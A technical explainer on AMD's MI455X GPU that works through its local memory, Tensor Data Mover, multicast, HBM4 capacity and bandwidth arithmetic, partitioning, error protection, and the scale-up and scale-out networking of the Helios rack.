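Each WGP has 320 KB of LDS and 64 KB of vector cache, the successor to the old L1. The hardware controls what stays in the vector cache, while the programmer chooses what goes into the LDS and when to overwrite it.

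| | MI355X compute unit | MI455X WGP |
|---|---|---|
| LDS | 160 KB | 320 KB |
| Vector cache | 32 KB | 64 KB |
| Total | 192 KB | 384 KB |
| Total for 256 blocks | 48 MB | 96 MB |

Some accounts divide the memory differently. ServeTheHome describes a 320 KB memory with 256 KB for local data and 64 KB for the vector cache. That would give 320 KB × 256 = 80 MB for the whole GPU, but AMD gives 96 MB, which requires 384 KB per WGP. (One FCD's L2 also happens to be 96 MB, but it is a separate memory.)

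The physical layout confirms the larger figure. *A Deep Dive into LDS Optimizations on AMD Instinct MI450 GPUs*, a post by Plavsic and Zaghen on AMD's developer blog, describes the memory of gfx1250 chips as six 64 KB partitions, five for the LDS and one for the vector cache. Software can't change this division. Before the launch, Chips and Cheese had inferred from the compiler code that the memory was 448 KB with an adjustable split.

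The larger LDS lets software request data well before using it. A WGP might multiply 8-bit matrices in steps, each using a 256 × 128 tile of matrix A and a 128 × 256 tile of matrix B. The tiles take up 64 KB, and at peak speed the WGP finishes a step in 213 nanoseconds. If data takes 800 nanoseconds to arrive from HBM, the WGP has to request tiles four steps ahead. With the pair in use, that makes five pairs, which exactly fill 320 KB. A compute unit in the MI355X takes 853 nanoseconds for the same step, so it needs only two pairs, or 128 KB.

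### Getting data out of the LDS

The LDS can deliver 512 bytes per cycle, twice as much as in the MI355X, through two 256-byte ports. Each port serves one pair of the WGP's vector units. If both pairs request data from the same 64 KB partition at the same time, one has to wait, so software must arrange the data to avoid these conflicts to reach the full rate.

Plavsic and Zaghen measured the effect with a kernel that only reads the LDS. Four wavefronts took 323 cycles to read 64 KB of data from one partition and 196 cycles when the data was divided between two, a speedup of 1.65 times. After allowing for startup time, the sustained rates were 255 and 510 bytes per cycle, almost exactly the limits for one port and two. The faster arrangement took up 96 KB of LDS instead of 64 KB because the second half of the data had to start in a new partition.

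Real kernels do arithmetic while they read, which can hide some of the waiting. But in the example with 256-wide tiles, four wavefronts that each calculate a quarter of the result together read 256 bytes per cycle. This is the most one port can deliver, so any further delay would slow the multiplication.

A matrix unit needs its inputs in a fixed order, and a matrix stored in a different order would normally require many small reads. To avoid this, the chip has load instructions that rearrange numbers as they move from the LDS to the registers. In a 16-bit kernel for attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones, these instructions reduced the LDS loads in the program from 1,024 to 128. Without them, the compiler used 512 registers instead of 308 and still had to move 233 registers' worth of values to memory.

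### How the Tensor Data Mover copies a tile

Without special hardware, the threads of a kernel have to calculate the addresses of a tile, load the data into registers and store it in the LDS. For the 32 KB tile of A in the earlier example, one wavefront would need 64 loads and 64 stores, even at 16 bytes per thread. To have the whole tile on its way at once, it would tie up 256 registers per thread. The Tensor Data Mover (TDM), of which each WGP has one, takes over this work:

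1. The program writes a descriptor that states where the array starts in memory, how large it is in each dimension, how far apart its rows are and how large a tile to copy. According to LLVM's *AMDGPU DMA Operations*, a descriptor for a two-dimensional array takes up two groups of scalar registers (48 bytes), and one for more dimensions takes up four (80 bytes).
2. The program sets the tile's position within the array, and a wavefront issues a load instruction.
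3. The TDM calculates the addresses and checks them against the array's bounds, so that a tile at the edge can't pick up unrelated data stored next to the array.
4. The data goes into the LDS without passing through registers. Meanwhile, the wavefront can multiply tiles that arrived earlier.
5. A counter keeps track of unfinished transfers. The program waits until the counter shows that the tile has arrived, then loads it from the LDS into registers for the matrix units.

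Tiles can have up to five dimensions. A batch of color videos, for example, has five: video, frame, row, column and color channel. The TDM can also copy a tile from the LDS back to memory.

Transfers that bypass registers are only partly new in the MI455X, although AMD presents them as new. LLVM lists instructions for older Instinct chips that load data directly into the LDS. On the MI355X, these instructions can move up to 16 bytes per thread, with each thread supplying an address. The new features include the descriptor, which covers a whole tile at once, and direct transfers from the LDS to memory.

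AMD's white paper says the TDM bypasses registers, while Tom's Hardware's *AMD takes the wraps off its Instinct MI455X AI accelerator* says it bypasses intermediate caches. AMD's version is more likely to be correct, because Triton's TDM functions include one that prefetches a tile into L2, which would be pointless if TDM loads bypassed that cache.

The TDM can also gather rows from different parts of an array. This suits mixture-of-experts models, where the tokens for one expert are scattered through the batch. According to Triton, one instruction can gather up to 16 rows with 16-bit row numbers, or eight with 32-bit ones. The expert with 27 tokens in the earlier example would therefore need two instructions with 16-bit row numbers, or four with 32-bit ones.

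A simple tile may still need more than one instruction. If software divides the tile between LDS partitions to avoid conflicts, each wavefront can copy only one piece per instruction. In an example from Plavsic and Zaghen, four wavefronts needed two TDM instructions to load a matrix in eight narrow strips. Dividing the matrix into two wide strips reduced this to one instruction and fully used each 128-byte line the cache delivered.

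### Comparison with Nvidia's Tensor Memory Accelerator

The TDM's counterpart on Nvidia's chips since Hopper is the Tensor Memory Accelerator (TMA), which also uses a descriptor to copy tiles of up to five dimensions into a local memory. Triton's documentation describes AMD's and Nvidia's copy operations in almost the same words.

Software controls tile copies differently on Nvidia's chips and the MI455X. On Nvidia's chips, a program passes the tile's coordinates with each copy instruction and can leave the descriptor unchanged. On the MI455X, it writes the new position into the descriptor before each copy. Triton makes this a separate step because its timing affects performance. Nvidia's operation also requires a barrier, an object in local memory that signals when the data has arrived. AMD's can use one too, but the transfer counter is enough for a simple wait. Developers moving from Nvidia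 therefore have to rewrite the instructions that position tiles and wait for them.

### Multicast and the broadcast arbitrator

In a large matrix multiplication, neighboring WGPs often need the same tile. Normally, each reads it from L2 separately. With multicast, the chip reads the tile once and delivers a copy to the LDS of every WGP that needs it.

Multicast works within a cluster of workgroups, all in one shader engine. The load instruction includes a bit mask that selects which workgroups in the cluster take part. The tile then goes to a unit called the broadcast arbitrator, which appears to make the copies. Chips and Cheese reports that each shader engine has one arbitrator, which also combines outgoing writes.

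ServeTheHome's account of AMD's Hot Chips talk mentions a "4 MB L2 broadcast arbitrator". AMD's white paper lists no such 4 MB memory. Each XCD in the MI355X has a 4 MB L2, so ServeTheHome may have combined two separate items.

As an example, four WGPs might calculate neighboring parts of a result. They all need tile A, but each has its own B tile.

| Reads from L2 | Without multicast | With multicast |
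|---|---|---|
| Tile A | 4 | 1 |
| Tiles B1 to B4 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 8 | 5 |

AMD advertises "up to 4x" bandwidth amplification. In this example, one read of tile A replaces four, but the B tiles aren't shared. If all the tiles are the same size, total L2 traffic falls by 37.5%, an overall gain of 1.6x. Sharing only A among more WGPs can't raise that gain above 2x, because every WGP still has to read its own B tile.

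Software has to share both matrices to get the full factor of four. It could arrange 16 WGPs in a 4 × 4 grid, with each row sharing an A tile and each column sharing a B tile. That would take eight reads instead of 32. A shader engine has exactly 16 WGPs, so AMD may have intended this arrangement, although it does not say so.

Even the smaller gain can determine whether the L2 limits the chip's speed. In the earlier example with 256-wide tiles, a WGP needs 64 KB every 512 cycles, or 128 bytes per cycle. The L2 can supply only 88 bytes per cycle to each WGP, which would limit the matrix units to 69% of their peak. If groups of four WGPs share their A tiles, each WGP needs only 80 bytes per cycle, which the L2 can supply.

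The WGPs in a cluster have to stay roughly in step, because each needs free space in its LDS when the shared tile arrives. The chip provides barriers at which workgroups wait until the whole cluster has caught up, so a slow WGP can delay the others.

Multicast reduces traffic to L2 far more than traffic to HBM, because without it the first read would usually leave a copy in L2 for later reads. It therefore does little to speed up answers to a single user, since their speed depends on HBM bandwidth.

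## HBM4 memory: capacity and bandwidth

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM, the usual main memory of computers, stacked vertically and placed beside the processor. The MI455X has twelve stacks of HBM4, the fourth main generation. Their capacity determines how large a model one chip can hold, and their bandwidth limits how fast the chip can answer a single user.

### Inside a stack

DRAM stores each bit as an electric charge in a capacitor. HBM stacks several DRAM dies on a base die and connects them with through-silicon vias, the same kind of vertical wire that carries current through the FCDs. The base die passes data between the DRAM and the processor. Manufacturers used to make it with a DRAM process. For HBM4 they use a logic process, which lets them add more circuitry, according to *A Hybrid GPU and Processing-Near-Memory Architecture with Shared DRAM* (2026).

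Each HBM4 stack has 32 independent channels with 64 data pins each. Each channel consists of two pseudo channels, which share command wires but transfer data separately through 32 pins each.

DRAM copies a whole row of bits into a buffer before the processor reads from it, 32 bytes at a time. *NOVA* (2026), a design study for language-model hardware, assumes that HBM4 rows are 1 KB and that a bank, a section of DRAM with its own buffer, needs 45 nanoseconds between opening one row and the next. At the MI455X's pin speed, a pseudo channel transfers 32 bytes in about 1 nanosecond. If software used only 32 bytes from each row, the pseudo channel would have to rotate among more than 40 banks to transfer data continuously, but a few banks would be enough if software used whole rows.

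Language models mostly read memory in long consecutive stretches, so they can approach peak bandwidth more easily than programs that read from scattered addresses. *RoMe* (Nam, Baek and colleagues, 2025) examined DeepSeek-V3, Grok 1 and Llama 3 and found that most reads of weights and key-value caches cover several hundred kilobytes or more of consecutive data.

### Twice as many pins

DRAM's internal speed has risen only modestly over the generations, so each bank delivers data about as fast as it used to. Nam and colleagues explain that designers have increased HBM's bandwidth by having more banks deliver data at once. Earlier generations doubled the number of channels but halved the width of each, and relied on faster pins. HBM4 doubles the number of channels from 16 to 32 and keeps their width, so each stack has 2,048 data pins instead of 1,024.

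JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, published the HBM4 standard in April 2025. It allows up to 8 Gbit/s per pin, or about 2 TB/s per stack.

Twelve HBM4 stacks with 32 channels each have 384 channels in total, but Chips and Cheese and StorageReview both count 192 in the MI455X. With 192 channels, each would have 128 pins, twice the width in the HBM4 standard. The MI455X also has 192 blocks of L2 cache, so AMD probably connects two HBM4 channels to each block and counts the pair as one.

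### Where 432 GB and 23.3 TB/s come from

Each DRAM die in the MI455X's stacks holds 24 Gbit, or 3 GB, and each stack has twelve of them:

12 dies × 3 GB = 36 GB per stack

12 stacks × 36 GB = 432 GB

The MI355X's eight HBM3E stacks also hold 36 GB each, so the whole increase in capacity comes from the four additional stacks. ServeTheHome says capacity rose only 1.5-fold because DRAM density is growing slowly. The HBM4 standard allows stacks of 16 dies with 32 Gbit each, and twelve such stacks would hold 768 GB.

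Peak bandwidth is the number of pins multiplied by the speed of each, divided by eight to convert bits to bytes:

12 stacks × 2,048 pins × 7.6 Gbit/s ÷ 8 = 23,347 GB/s, or 23.3 TB/s

The same calculation for the MI355X is 8 × 1,024 × 8 ÷ 8 = 8,192 GB/s. The MI455X has three times as many data pins, but each runs about 5% slower. AMD gives the bandwidth increase as 2.91-fold, which is 23.3 TB/s divided by a rounded 8 TB/s. Without the rounding, the increase is about 2.84-fold.

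AMD's June 2025 preview listed a bandwidth of 19.6 TB/s. By the same formula, with the same 24,576 pins, that requires 6.4 Gbit/s per pin. Zuhair's *JEDEC Moving Towards HBM4 Spec Finalization* gives this speed for the preliminary HBM4 specification. JEDEC had already raised the limit to 8 Gbit/s by the time of the preview, so AMD may have chosen a cautious number while it waited to see how fast real stacks would run. AMD does not appear to have explained the later increase to 7.6 Gbit/s.

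### A wide interface at a modest speed

Adding memory stacks or running their pins faster increases bandwidth. AMD's MI455X has more stacks than Nvidia's Rubin, which has eight and runs their pins faster, at about 10.7 Gbit/s.

AMD's choice of pin speed makes it easier to find suitable memory. Manufacturers test finished stacks and sort them into bins by the speed at which they work reliably. The MI455X's pins run slightly below the limit in the standard, so AMD can use stacks from lower bins than Nvidia can. Shan and colleagues report that memory suppliers had to rework their HBM4 to reach Nvidia's target, which held back production for Rubin until they solved the problem.

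AMD (2026) announced in March a memorandum of understanding with Samsung on the "primary" supply of HBM4 for the MI455X. Samsung makes the base die of its HBM4 with a 4 nm logic process and rates the memory at up to 13 Gbit/s per pin. The MI455X runs it at less than 60% of that speed. A memorandum is weaker than a purchase contract, and the announcement gives no quantities. The word "primary" suggests that AMD expects to buy from other manufacturers too.

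Because of its additional stacks, each MI455X needs 144 DRAM dies, compared with 96 for a chip with eight stacks of the same height. When DRAM is scarce, AMD may therefore find it harder to get enough stacks, though it may find it easier to get ones that are fast enough.

More pins also require more wiring. ServeTheHome says AMD had to route about 25,000 connections while using CoWoS-L for the first time. That number covers only the data pins. According to Nam and colleagues, each HBM4 channel needs another 18 pins for commands, which adds 6,912 connections across the twelve stacks.

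### Did bandwidth keep up with arithmetic?

New chips usually increase arithmetic throughput more than memory bandwidth. ServeTheHome calls the MI455X a rare exception, with more bandwidth per operation than the MI355X, and considers this a major reason for its greater efficiency. However, whether the MI455X has more bandwidth per operation depends on the number format.

The table gives the operations per byte that each chip needs to reach its peak dense rate. The MI355X's rates come from AMD's brochure for that chip, and its bandwidth is rounded to 8 TB/s.

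| Format | MI355X, operations per byte | MI455X, operations per byte | Change in bandwidth per operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, BF16 | 315 | 216 | +46% |
| MXFP6 | 1,258 | 864 | +46% |
| FP8, MXFP8 | 629 | 864 | −27% |
| MXFP4 | 1,258 | 1,728 | −27% |

ServeTheHome's claim is right for 16-bit and 6-bit formats, where arithmetic throughput only doubled. In FP8 and 4-bit formats, throughput quadrupled, so bandwidth per operation fell by about a quarter. AMD promotes these formats most for the MI455X, and ServeTheHome reports the fourfold increase in the same article. The claim would hold for every format in the table if the comparison used the MI355X's sparse rates for FP8 and below, but ServeTheHome does not mention sparsity there.

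On the MI355X, about 315 tokens have to share each fetch of the weights to reach the peak arithmetic rate. This number is the same for 16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit weights because each halving of the weight size doubles the arithmetic rate. On the MI455X, the number is 216 for 16-bit weights and 432 for 8-bit and 4-bit weights. A 4-bit model serving 315 users per batch could therefore saturate the MI355X's matrix units but would reach only about 73% of the MI455X's peak, although that would still be almost three times as many operations per second.

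### A 600-billion-parameter model on one chip

Consider a hypothetical mixture-of-experts model with 600 billion parameters (another word for weights), of which it uses 32 billion for each token. At 4.25 bits per parameter, the size of MXFP4 with its scales, it takes up:

600 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 319 GB

The model fits in one MI455X and leaves 113 GB for everything else. It doesn't fit in the MI355X's 288 GB. (Memory makers count 2^30 bytes as a gigabyte, so the MI355X really holds about 309 billion bytes, but that is still too little.)

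For each new token, the chip has to read the 32 billion parameters that the token uses:

32 billion × 4.25 ÷ 8 = 17 GB

At 23.3 TB/s, this takes 0.73 milliseconds, so a single user can get at most about 1,370 tokens per second. At the MI355X's 8 TB/s, the limit would be about 470, but this is only a bandwidth comparison because a single MI355X can't hold the model. Splitting the model between two would raise the limit to about 940, ignoring the time the chips spend exchanging results.

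Neither chip would reach its limit in practice, partly because it also has to read the key-value cache. Suppose the cache takes up 100 KB per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens then has a 10 GB cache, and the chip has to read 27 GB instead of 17 GB for each new token, which lowers the limit to about 860 tokens per second. The 113 GB of free memory has room for only eleven such conversations, and in reality fewer, because intermediate results need space too.

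Real programs also don't reach the full 23.3 TB/s. AMD has measured 20 TB/s in one part of text generation, which would lower the original limit to about 1,180 tokens per second.

The gaps between kernels matter even more at this speed. With the earlier example's 600 kernels per token and gaps of 2 microseconds, the gaps take 1.2 milliseconds per token, longer than reading the weights. The gaps and the weight reads together limit the MI455X to about 520 tokens per second. A chip with 8 TB/s and the same gaps would manage about 300, so the new memory's advantage would shrink from 2.9 times to 1.7 times. For single users to benefit fully from HBM4, AMD therefore needs its reworked command processor to shorten the gaps.

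Methods such as speculative decoding can raise the limit. A small model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so a single pass can produce several tokens. The gain is smaller for mixture-of-experts models, because different tokens use different experts and the chip must read more weights per pass.

The same problem appears when the chip serves many users at once, if the batch is large enough to use every expert. Each step has to read all 319 GB, which takes 13.7 milliseconds and limits each user to at most 73 tokens per second. With 200 users, the chip could produce up to 14,600 tokens per second in total, ignoring their caches.

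### Dividing the memory into partitions

A small model can't make good use of 432 GB, or even of the 216 GB in half a chip, so operators can also divide the MI455X into four or eight partitions. For each partition, the table lists an equal share of the peak bandwidth.

| Partitions | XCDs in each | Memory in each | Share of bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 432 GB | 23.3 TB/s |
| 2 | 4 | 216 GB | 11.7 TB/s |
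| 4 | 2 | 108 GB | 5.8 TB/s |
| 8 | 1 | 54 GB | 2.9 TB/s |

The MI355X offers the same numbers of partitions, but its smallest has 36 GB. A model with 80 billion parameters at 4.25 bits each takes up 42.5 GB, so it fits in the smallest partition of an MI455X but not of an MI355X.

A separate setting determines how the chip spreads addresses over the memory stacks. In NPS1 mode, consecutive blocks of data go to all twelve stacks, so reading even one large array uses the full bandwidth. NPS2 creates two memory domains, each with one FCD and its six stacks. StorageReview reports that this removes most of the traffic that keeps the two L2 caches consistent, because the domains no longer share data.

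AMD's diagrams show only two memory domains, even when the chip is divided into four or eight partitions. An eighth of the memory is one and a half stacks, so eight partitions can't each have whole stacks to themselves. Four of them probably share all six stacks on their side, as well as the L2 cache. If so, a partition that reads memory heavily could slow down the other three, even though it can't read their data.

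Cloud companies can assign each partition to a different customer's virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The MI455X supports SR-IOV, a standard that lets one device appear as several, for up to eight virtual machines. According to StorageReview, the memory system isolates these virtual machines from one another in every NPS mode.

### Protection against memory errors

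The twelve stacks hold about 3.7 trillion bits, and a Helios rack has more than 10,000 DRAM dies. Occasional errors are inevitable at that scale, because radiation can flip a bit and cells can wear out or lose their charge too quickly. One wrong bit in a weight might not noticeably affect a model's answers, but one in a memory address could crash a training run on thousands of GPUs.

The MI455X supports error-correcting code (ECC), according to AMD's product page. The hardware stores check bits with the data and uses them when reading the data back to correct small errors and detect many larger ones. AMD does not state how many wrong bits the MI455X can correct at once.

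Page retirement takes a page, a block of memory addresses that the system manages as a unit, out of use when part of it keeps failing. The MI355X already had this feature. AMD says CDNA 5's "refined" version gives more proactive protection, but doesn't explain what changed. Retirement matters because nobody can replace a faulty memory stack once TSMC has built it into the package.

HBM4 also has a defense against row hammer, a fault in which a program opens one DRAM row so often that neighboring rows lose their charge. The memory controller can direct the DRAM to refresh the rows at risk before their contents change. The defense matters most when customers share a chip, because an attacker could use row hammer to alter another customer's data.

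Shan and colleagues write that Microsoft stopped buying AMD's accelerators after the MI300X, partly because of unreliable Samsung memory and partly because of poor software. Microsoft has since ordered the MI455X, for which Samsung is again the main memory supplier. AMD says it has worked with its memory partners to improve quality but has published no failure rates.

### The second tier of memory that AMD dropped

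Earlier plans for the MI455X apparently included a second, larger memory. Shan and colleagues report that it would have been up to 1 TB of LPDDR for each GPU, on the module that carries the package. LPDDR, the low-power memory in phones and laptops, is much slower than HBM but cheaper per gigabyte.

The LPDDR was most likely meant to hold key-value caches. When a user pauses between questions, the conversation's cache sits unused in HBM. The chip could move it to LPDDR and bring it back when the user returns, instead of processing the whole conversation again. In the example above, 1 TB would hold about 100 conversations of 100,000 tokens, compared with eleven in the free HBM.

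AMD never announced LPDDR memory for the MI455X, but HotHardware's *AMD MI455X Could Combine HBM4 And LPDDR For Massive AI Memory Capacity* pointed out what look like LPDDR packages on both sides of the GPU in a video from AMD's CES presentation in January 2026. It suggested that the packages might connect to the base dies of the HBM4 stacks, though it called this mostly speculation and warned that the video might not show the real product.

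The final module does not include the LPDDR. Shan and colleagues believe that AMD removed it because memory was in short supply, but AMD does not appear to have commented. Operators can still move idle caches to the host processor's memory. A standard Helios tray has 1 TB of this memory for four GPUs, about 256 GB each, which is a quarter of what the LPDDR would have provided.

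## Links to other GPUs, the host processor and the network

The MI455X package has three kinds of external link. Scale-up links connect it to the other GPUs in its rack, a host link connects it to the processor that runs the operating system, and scale-out links connect it to other racks through network cards. The table compares their peak bandwidth and the time each would take to move 10 GB, the size of the key-value cache in the earlier 100,000-token conversation example.

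| Link | Each direction | Both directions | Time to send 10 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | 1.8 TB/s | 3.6 TB/s | 5.6 ms |
| Scale-out, three cards | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s | 33 ms |
| Scale-out, two cards | 200 GB/s | 400 GB/s | 50 ms |
| Host link | 128 GB/s | 256 GB/s | 78 ms |

All of these are slow compared with the chip's own HBM4, which can deliver 10 GB in 0.4 milliseconds.

### The host link

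An idle cache that moves to the host processor's memory travels over the host link, which has 16 lanes of 64 Gbit/s:

16 × 64 Gbit/s ÷ 8 = 128 GB/s in each direction, or 256 GB/s in both

The MI355X used PCIe, the standard connection for add-in cards, for this purpose. The MI455X uses AMD's own Infinity Fabric instead. ServeTheHome describes this link as effectively a PCIe Gen6 connection with cache coherence.

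Coherence means the hardware keeps the processor's cached copies of GPU memory up to date. If the host processor has read a table that lists where each user's key-value cache is in GPU memory, and the GPU then changes an entry, the hardware on a coherent link prevents the processor from using its old copy. Without coherence, software has to discard or refresh the copy at the right moment, which takes time and is easy to get wrong. The host processor needs a matching Infinity Fabric interface, which AMD built into its EPYC 9006 SP7 server processors.

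One host processor serves four GPUs in a Helios rack. To send data to all four at full speed, it has to read 512 GB/s from its memory. That is about a third of the 1.6 TB/s that AMD lists for the memory, so the links limit the transfer rate before the memory does.

### Why 600 GB/s takes three network cards

GPUs in different racks communicate by remote direct memory access (RDMA) rather than by sharing memory. In RDMA, a network card writes data straight into the memory of a distant GPU. AMD's card for this network, the Pensando Vulcano, has one 800 Gbit/s port, which carries 100 GB/s in each direction, or 200 GB/s in total. AMD's figure of 600 GB/s per GPU therefore requires three cards. That is six times the MI355X's 100 GB/s, which came from a single 400 Gbit/s card. With two Vulcano cards per GPU, the increase is fourfold.

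The MI455X can connect to its network cards through either two 16-lane PCIe Gen6 links or three 8-lane UALink links, so a third card requires UALink. Because UALink lanes run twice as fast, each card has 128 GB/s in each direction to the GPU with either option, more than its network port can use. ServeTheHome's total of 384 GB/s for three UALink links is the capacity between the GPU and its cards, but the cards' network ports can carry only 300 GB/s.

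Buyers of Helios can choose two or three network cards per GPU, according to ServeTheHome. Shan and colleagues expect most buyers to choose two, which would give a rack 28.8 TB/s of scale-out bandwidth instead of the 43 TB/s that AMD advertises.

The third card may not add much speed. AMD's *AI Networking Built for Scale* (2026) says it can shorten a job by up to 13%. Fierce Network's *AMD's Helios bets AI networking on open Ethernet* notes that AMD modeled this gain and did not measure it. The footnote describes a simulation that compares three cards per GPU with two when training on 8,000 MI455X GPUs. Going from two cards to three cuts network transfer time by at most a third, so a job must spend about 39% of its time waiting for the scale-out network with two cards to finish 13% sooner with three. AMD assumed that some of the communication could not overlap with computation. Developers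 who overlap more of it would gain less from the third card.

Vulcano is also designed to use its bandwidth more efficiently. Training produces a few very large streams of data, and an ordinary Ethernet network usually keeps each stream on one path, so two streams can congest the same path while other paths are idle. Shan and colleagues explain that Vulcano spreads each stream's packets over many paths and writes them into GPU memory as they arrive, even if out of order. It resends only lost packets and shifts traffic away from paths that are filling up.

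### Scale-up: from seven links to 36

The MI455X has 36 scale-up links of 400 Gbit/s each, for a total of 1.8 TB/s in each direction, or 3.6 TB/s in both. That is about 3.4 times the MI355X's total of 1.07 TB/s, which comes from seven links of 153 GB/s each, counting both directions.

(Some accounts count 72 lanes of 200 Gbit/s or 18 adapters of 800 Gbit/s. These are the same links, and the total is 14,400 Gbit/s every time.)

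The older links used the signaling circuits of PCIe 5.0, which AMD ran at 1.2 times their normal speed, according to SemiAnalysis' *AMD Advancing AI*. With 16 lanes per link, each normally running at 32 Gbit/s, that gives 16 × 32 × 1.2 = 614 Gbit/s, or 77 GB/s, in each direction, which matches AMD's figure.

The improvement is much greater than 3.4-fold when two GPUs exchange a lot of data. The MI355X works in groups of eight, and each of its seven links leads to a different GPU, so two GPUs have a direct connection of only 77 GB/s each way, even if their other links are idle. An MI455X can send data to a single GPU over all 36 links at once, at 1.8 TB/s, about 23 times as fast.

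### What UALoE is

UALoE stands for Ultra Accelerator Link over Ethernet. *Introducing UALink 200G 1.0 Specification* (Kalyanasundharam, 2025) describes UALink as an open standard that lets an accelerator directly read, write and perform atomic operations on another accelerator's memory. One program first shares a block of its GPU's memory, and a program on a second GPU maps that block into its own address space. The second GPU can then read the block with ordinary load instructions, without the first GPU having to answer a message.

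Native UALink uses Ethernet's electrical signaling but its own data format and error correction, according to Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects*. It therefore needs special switches. ServeTheHome reports that these were not available in time for Helios, so AMD put the memory requests into Ethernet packets, which existing switches can forward. The requests follow AMD's Infinity Fabric protocol.

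A normal Ethernet controller is large because it has to handle many kinds of traffic over long distances. UALoE handles only memory requests between GPUs a short distance apart, and AMD says this makes the control logic and data buffers much more compact. Shorter distances reduce the buffer space needed because a sender has to keep a copy of its data until the receiver confirms that it has arrived. At 400 Gbit/s, a round trip of 1 microsecond would require 50 KB of buffer space per link, while a round trip of 20 microseconds across a data center would require 1 MB. For 36 links per chip, the totals would be 1.8 MB and 36 MB.

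Tom's Hardware's *AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects* (2026) warned before the launch that Ethernet could mean higher latency, more protocol overhead and less predictable performance than a network designed for accelerators. Overhead does not seem to be a serious problem for large transfers, since AMD reported at Hot Chips a measured scale-up bandwidth of 3.2 TB/s, 89% of the peak.

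Latency matters more when GPUs exchange small amounts of data, as they do when several of them generate text together. A vector of 8,192 16-bit numbers takes up 16 KB, which a GPU can send in 9 nanoseconds at 1.8 TB/s, so nearly all the delay comes from passing through the switch and the controllers at each end. AMD's white paper calls the fabric low-latency but gives no figure. Packet packing should help. According to ServeTheHome's *AMD Helios MI400 System Architecture at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the hardware can adjust how it fills packets to trade bandwidth for latency.

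### Split DMA

A direct memory access (DMA) engine copies data between memories while the WGPs do other work. The MI455X divides DMA work between front-end units, which take requests from software, and back-end units, which are beside the UALoE links and move the data.

To copy 36 MB to another GPU, a program makes one request without specifying any links. A front-end unit splits the request into pieces and distributes them among the back-end units, each of which sends its share over its own link. If every link carries 1 MB, the copy takes 20 microseconds at the peak rate, compared with 720 microseconds over a single link.

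On the MI355X, the communication library had to account for which link led to which GPU, and it could use all seven links only by exchanging data with all seven neighbors at once. Developers no longer have to plan around these constraints on the MI455X. The MI455X also has additional back-end units for copies within its own memory.

Split DMA handles only copies that software submits to the DMA engines. When a WGP reads another GPU's memory directly, software controls how those requests are spread over the links, which matters when a link fails.

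### How 12 switches join 72 GPUs

AMD connects each of the 72 GPUs to 12 switches, with three links to each switch, for a total of 36 links per GPU. Data going from one GPU to any other passes through exactly one switch. Without switches, each GPU would need a direct link to each of the other 71.

The rack has 18 compute trays, each with four GPUs and one host processor. Six switch trays, each with two switches, sit in the middle of the rack, with nine compute trays above them and nine below, which keeps the cables short. The cabinet uses the Open Rack Wide format, which is 1.2 m wide and which Meta helped to develop.

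Each switch is a Broadcom Tomahawk 6 with 512 lanes of 200 Gbit/s. It serves 72 × 3 = 216 links, which use 432 lanes and carry 10.8 TB/s in each direction, or 21.6 TB/s in both. The other 80 lanes are idle. A tray has two switches and so carries 43.2 TB/s in both directions, although ServeTheHome gives 21.6 TB/s for a tray. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD had no alternative, because Broadcom is the only company selling a switch of this size with lanes this fast. They consider this dependence a risk to AMD's plans.

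Even two GPUs in the same tray communicate through a switch. A direct wire would be shorter, but AMD argues that software is simpler when all routes are equally fast, and that a switched network can give its full bandwidth to whichever pair of GPUs needs it. The switched network also gives every connection the same protection against faults.

The rack's totals are 72 times the figures for one GPU.

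| Specification | One MI455X | Helios rack |
|---|---|---|
| Peak 4-bit rate | 40.26 PFLOPS | 2,899 PFLOPS |
| HBM4 capacity | 432 GB | 31.1 TB |
| HBM4 bandwidth | 23.3 TB/s | 1,678 TB/s |
| Scale-up bandwidth, both directions | 3.6 TB/s | 259 TB/s |
| Scale-out bandwidth, three cards | 600 GB/s | 43.2 TB/s |

A model with 10 trillion parameters at 4.25 bits each takes up 5.3 TB. That is more than twice the 2.3 TB of memory in a server with eight MI355X chips, but it fits in the memory of 13 of the 72 GPUs in a Helios rack. Each GPU can read its own 432 GB about 13 times as fast as it can read the rest of the rack's 31 TB, so software still has to place data near the GPU that uses it most.

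### When a link, a switch or a tray fails

A Helios rack has 2,592 scale-up links, so some will fail. The hardware corrects brief errors by resending the data. For lasting failures, AMD gives an approximate loss of bandwidth, which readers can check by division.

| Failure | AMD's figure | Share of links lost | Bandwidth left per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| One link | 3% | 1/36 = 2.8% | 3.5 TB/s |
| One switch | 8% | 1/12 = 8.3% | 3.3 TB/s |
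| One switch tray | 17% | 1/6 = 16.7% | 3.0 TB/s |

The 3% applies only to the GPU that has lost the link, while the loss of a switch or tray affects all 72 GPUs. But during training, GPUs often have to wait for the slowest one, so one bad link can delay the others too. AMD's percentages also assume that traffic spreads evenly over the remaining links.

After a link failure, the DMA engines redirect their traffic automatically. Direct reads and writes by the WGPs take longer to recover because AMD's Fabric Manager software has to rebalance them, which takes about a second. Fabric Manager runs on three of the rack's switches and can keep running if one of them fails.

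If a compute tray fails, the network cannot recover the data that was in its memory, so the program has to restart from its last checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. Operators can limit the damage by dividing a rack into isolated groups of trays, called virtual pods, so that a failure stops only the work in its own pod. A training job that uses the whole rack as a single pod still stops entirely when one compute tray fails.

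Technicians can replace a tray without shutting down the rack or draining the coolant. The power, cooling and data connectors all engage as the tray slides in. ServeTheHome reports that inserting a switch tray takes 690 pounds of force.

### The dispute over retimers and cables

The scale-up network runs entirely over copper. Each 200 Gbit/s lane needs one pair of wires for sending and one for receiving, which makes 144 pairs per GPU and 10,368 for the rack. At this speed, a signal fades and blurs within a short distance, so AMD uses retimers and flyover cables. Retimers are chips that read the incoming bits and send them out again as a fresh signal. Flyover cables carry signals above the circuit board and weaken them less than the board's copper traces would.

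Shan and colleagues report that up to 85% of the links need retimers, more than 550 per rack, while Nvidia's equivalent cabling for NVLink needs none. They take the retimers as evidence that AMD's signaling circuits are weak, and suggest that supporting so many protocols may have compromised the circuits, or that they may just be inferior. Retimers add cost and use power, and engineers have to tune them when they first set up a rack.

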